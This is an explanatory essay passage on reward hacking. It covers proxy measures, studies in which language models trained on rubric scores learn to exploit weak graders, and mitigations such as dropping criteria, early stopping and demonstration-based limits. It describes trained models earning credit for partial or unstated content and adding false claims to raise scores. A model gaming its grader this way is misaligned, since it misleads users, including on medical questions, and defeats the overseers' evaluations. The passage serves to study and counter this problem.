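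Among human drivers, a clean record probably goes with leaving a safe gap, so the same six columns might be a good way to find careful people. But a clean record stops indicating a safe gap when training rewards something that a short gap makes easier. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A proxy is a measure that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed does worse than typical human drivers.

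### Gaming the grader and the rubric

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models trained on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. Every 25 training steps, three more capable models from different companies regraded the same responses with the same rubrics. The researchers took the criteria for which the trained model had just started to get credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three of these models rejected.

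| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| New credit the panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench | peaked at 0.293, then fell | reached 0.316, still rising |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the model had lost a quarter of its earlier improvement on HealthBench, but the weak grader's scores did not show this loss.

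The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Graders gave full credit when a response met only part of a requirement, credited content that the response had not stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. For example, a grader might give full credit for the dose alone when the requirement was "start with 150 units and explain why". The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in almost the same proportions.

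A better grader cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

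One reason may be how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and that they did not test whether changing the weights would solve the problem. The panel can also make mistakes, although on individual criteria it agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with each other.

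*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different model and a single stronger judge. On difficult health questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness doesn't explain these declines, because the stronger judge's score would then have kept rising too. However, the stronger judge's errors could have changed as the model's style changed. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reduce this uncertainty by planting known biases in their judge, so they can tell when the model starts to exploit them.

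Rao and Callison-Burch found a smaller effect when they trained a small model on rubric scores. The model's average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then declined in the last two of five passes through the data. At the best checkpoint, its score on 81 held-out prompts was 0.039 higher than before training. A second grader, scoring newly generated responses, found an improvement of only 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence of gaming, since both the grader and the responses had changed, but it shows how much an apparent gain can depend on the grader.

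To counter this, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same shortcut every time. They score all responses to a question on the same criteria to keep the comparison fair. With about half the criteria left out, their largest model averaged 57.4% on the research questions late in training, compared with 50.4% when all the criteria were used. Its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with all the criteria. This method can't add criteria that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

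A developer can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues take responses that the model writes with the rubric in its context and measure how much the probability it assigns them falls when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without being given it. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores, and in every run it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The gap would not reveal a flaw in the rubric itself, because the panel used the same rubric.

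### What demonstrations protect

A clone of the nice driver, given enough data and the right inputs, will keep the same gap to the car in front, even if nobody thought to measure that gap. Training also doesn't reward it for shortening the gap, since its score drops when it departs from the driver's choices. A user who worries that their measures leave something out therefore has good reason to record some driving.

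The protection depends on how the algorithm uses the recordings. Abbeel and Ng's method compares only the listed features, so it could accept policy C if none of them captured the gap. An adversarial method can use any detail in its discriminator's input, but the maze experiment shows that the resulting reward may be useless to a new agent. Cloning uses all of the network's input, but only in situations like the recorded ones. Policies trained for the first maze ran straight into the wall in the second.

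Demonstrations can also limit what an optimiser does with a flawed measure. Suppose a clone of the nice driver tailgates in 1% of its drives. The user then trains it further on the six columns and the overtaking reward, with a rule that no kind of drive may become more than twice as likely as it was under the clone. The new policy can then tailgate in at most 2% of drives, however strongly the reward favours tailgating. The KL penalty common in language-model training has a similar purpose but is looser, because it limits the average change, not the change for each kind of drive.

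The same rule also limits improvement. If the clone handles a difficult merge well in 5% of drives, further training can raise that to only 10%. The rule would also allow the agent to tailgate in 80% of drives if the demonstrator did so in 40%. The user has to decide how far to trust the measure over the demonstrator, and should trust the measure less when the recordings are good and the list of features is short.

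Once the agent is trained, the user can also train a classifier to distinguish its drives from the demonstrator's, using everything in the recordings and not just the six columns. For policy C, the classifier would probably detect the short gaps without anyone having to think of following distance beforehand. A difference it finds might be harmless, such as smoother steering, so a person still has to look at the drives and judge.
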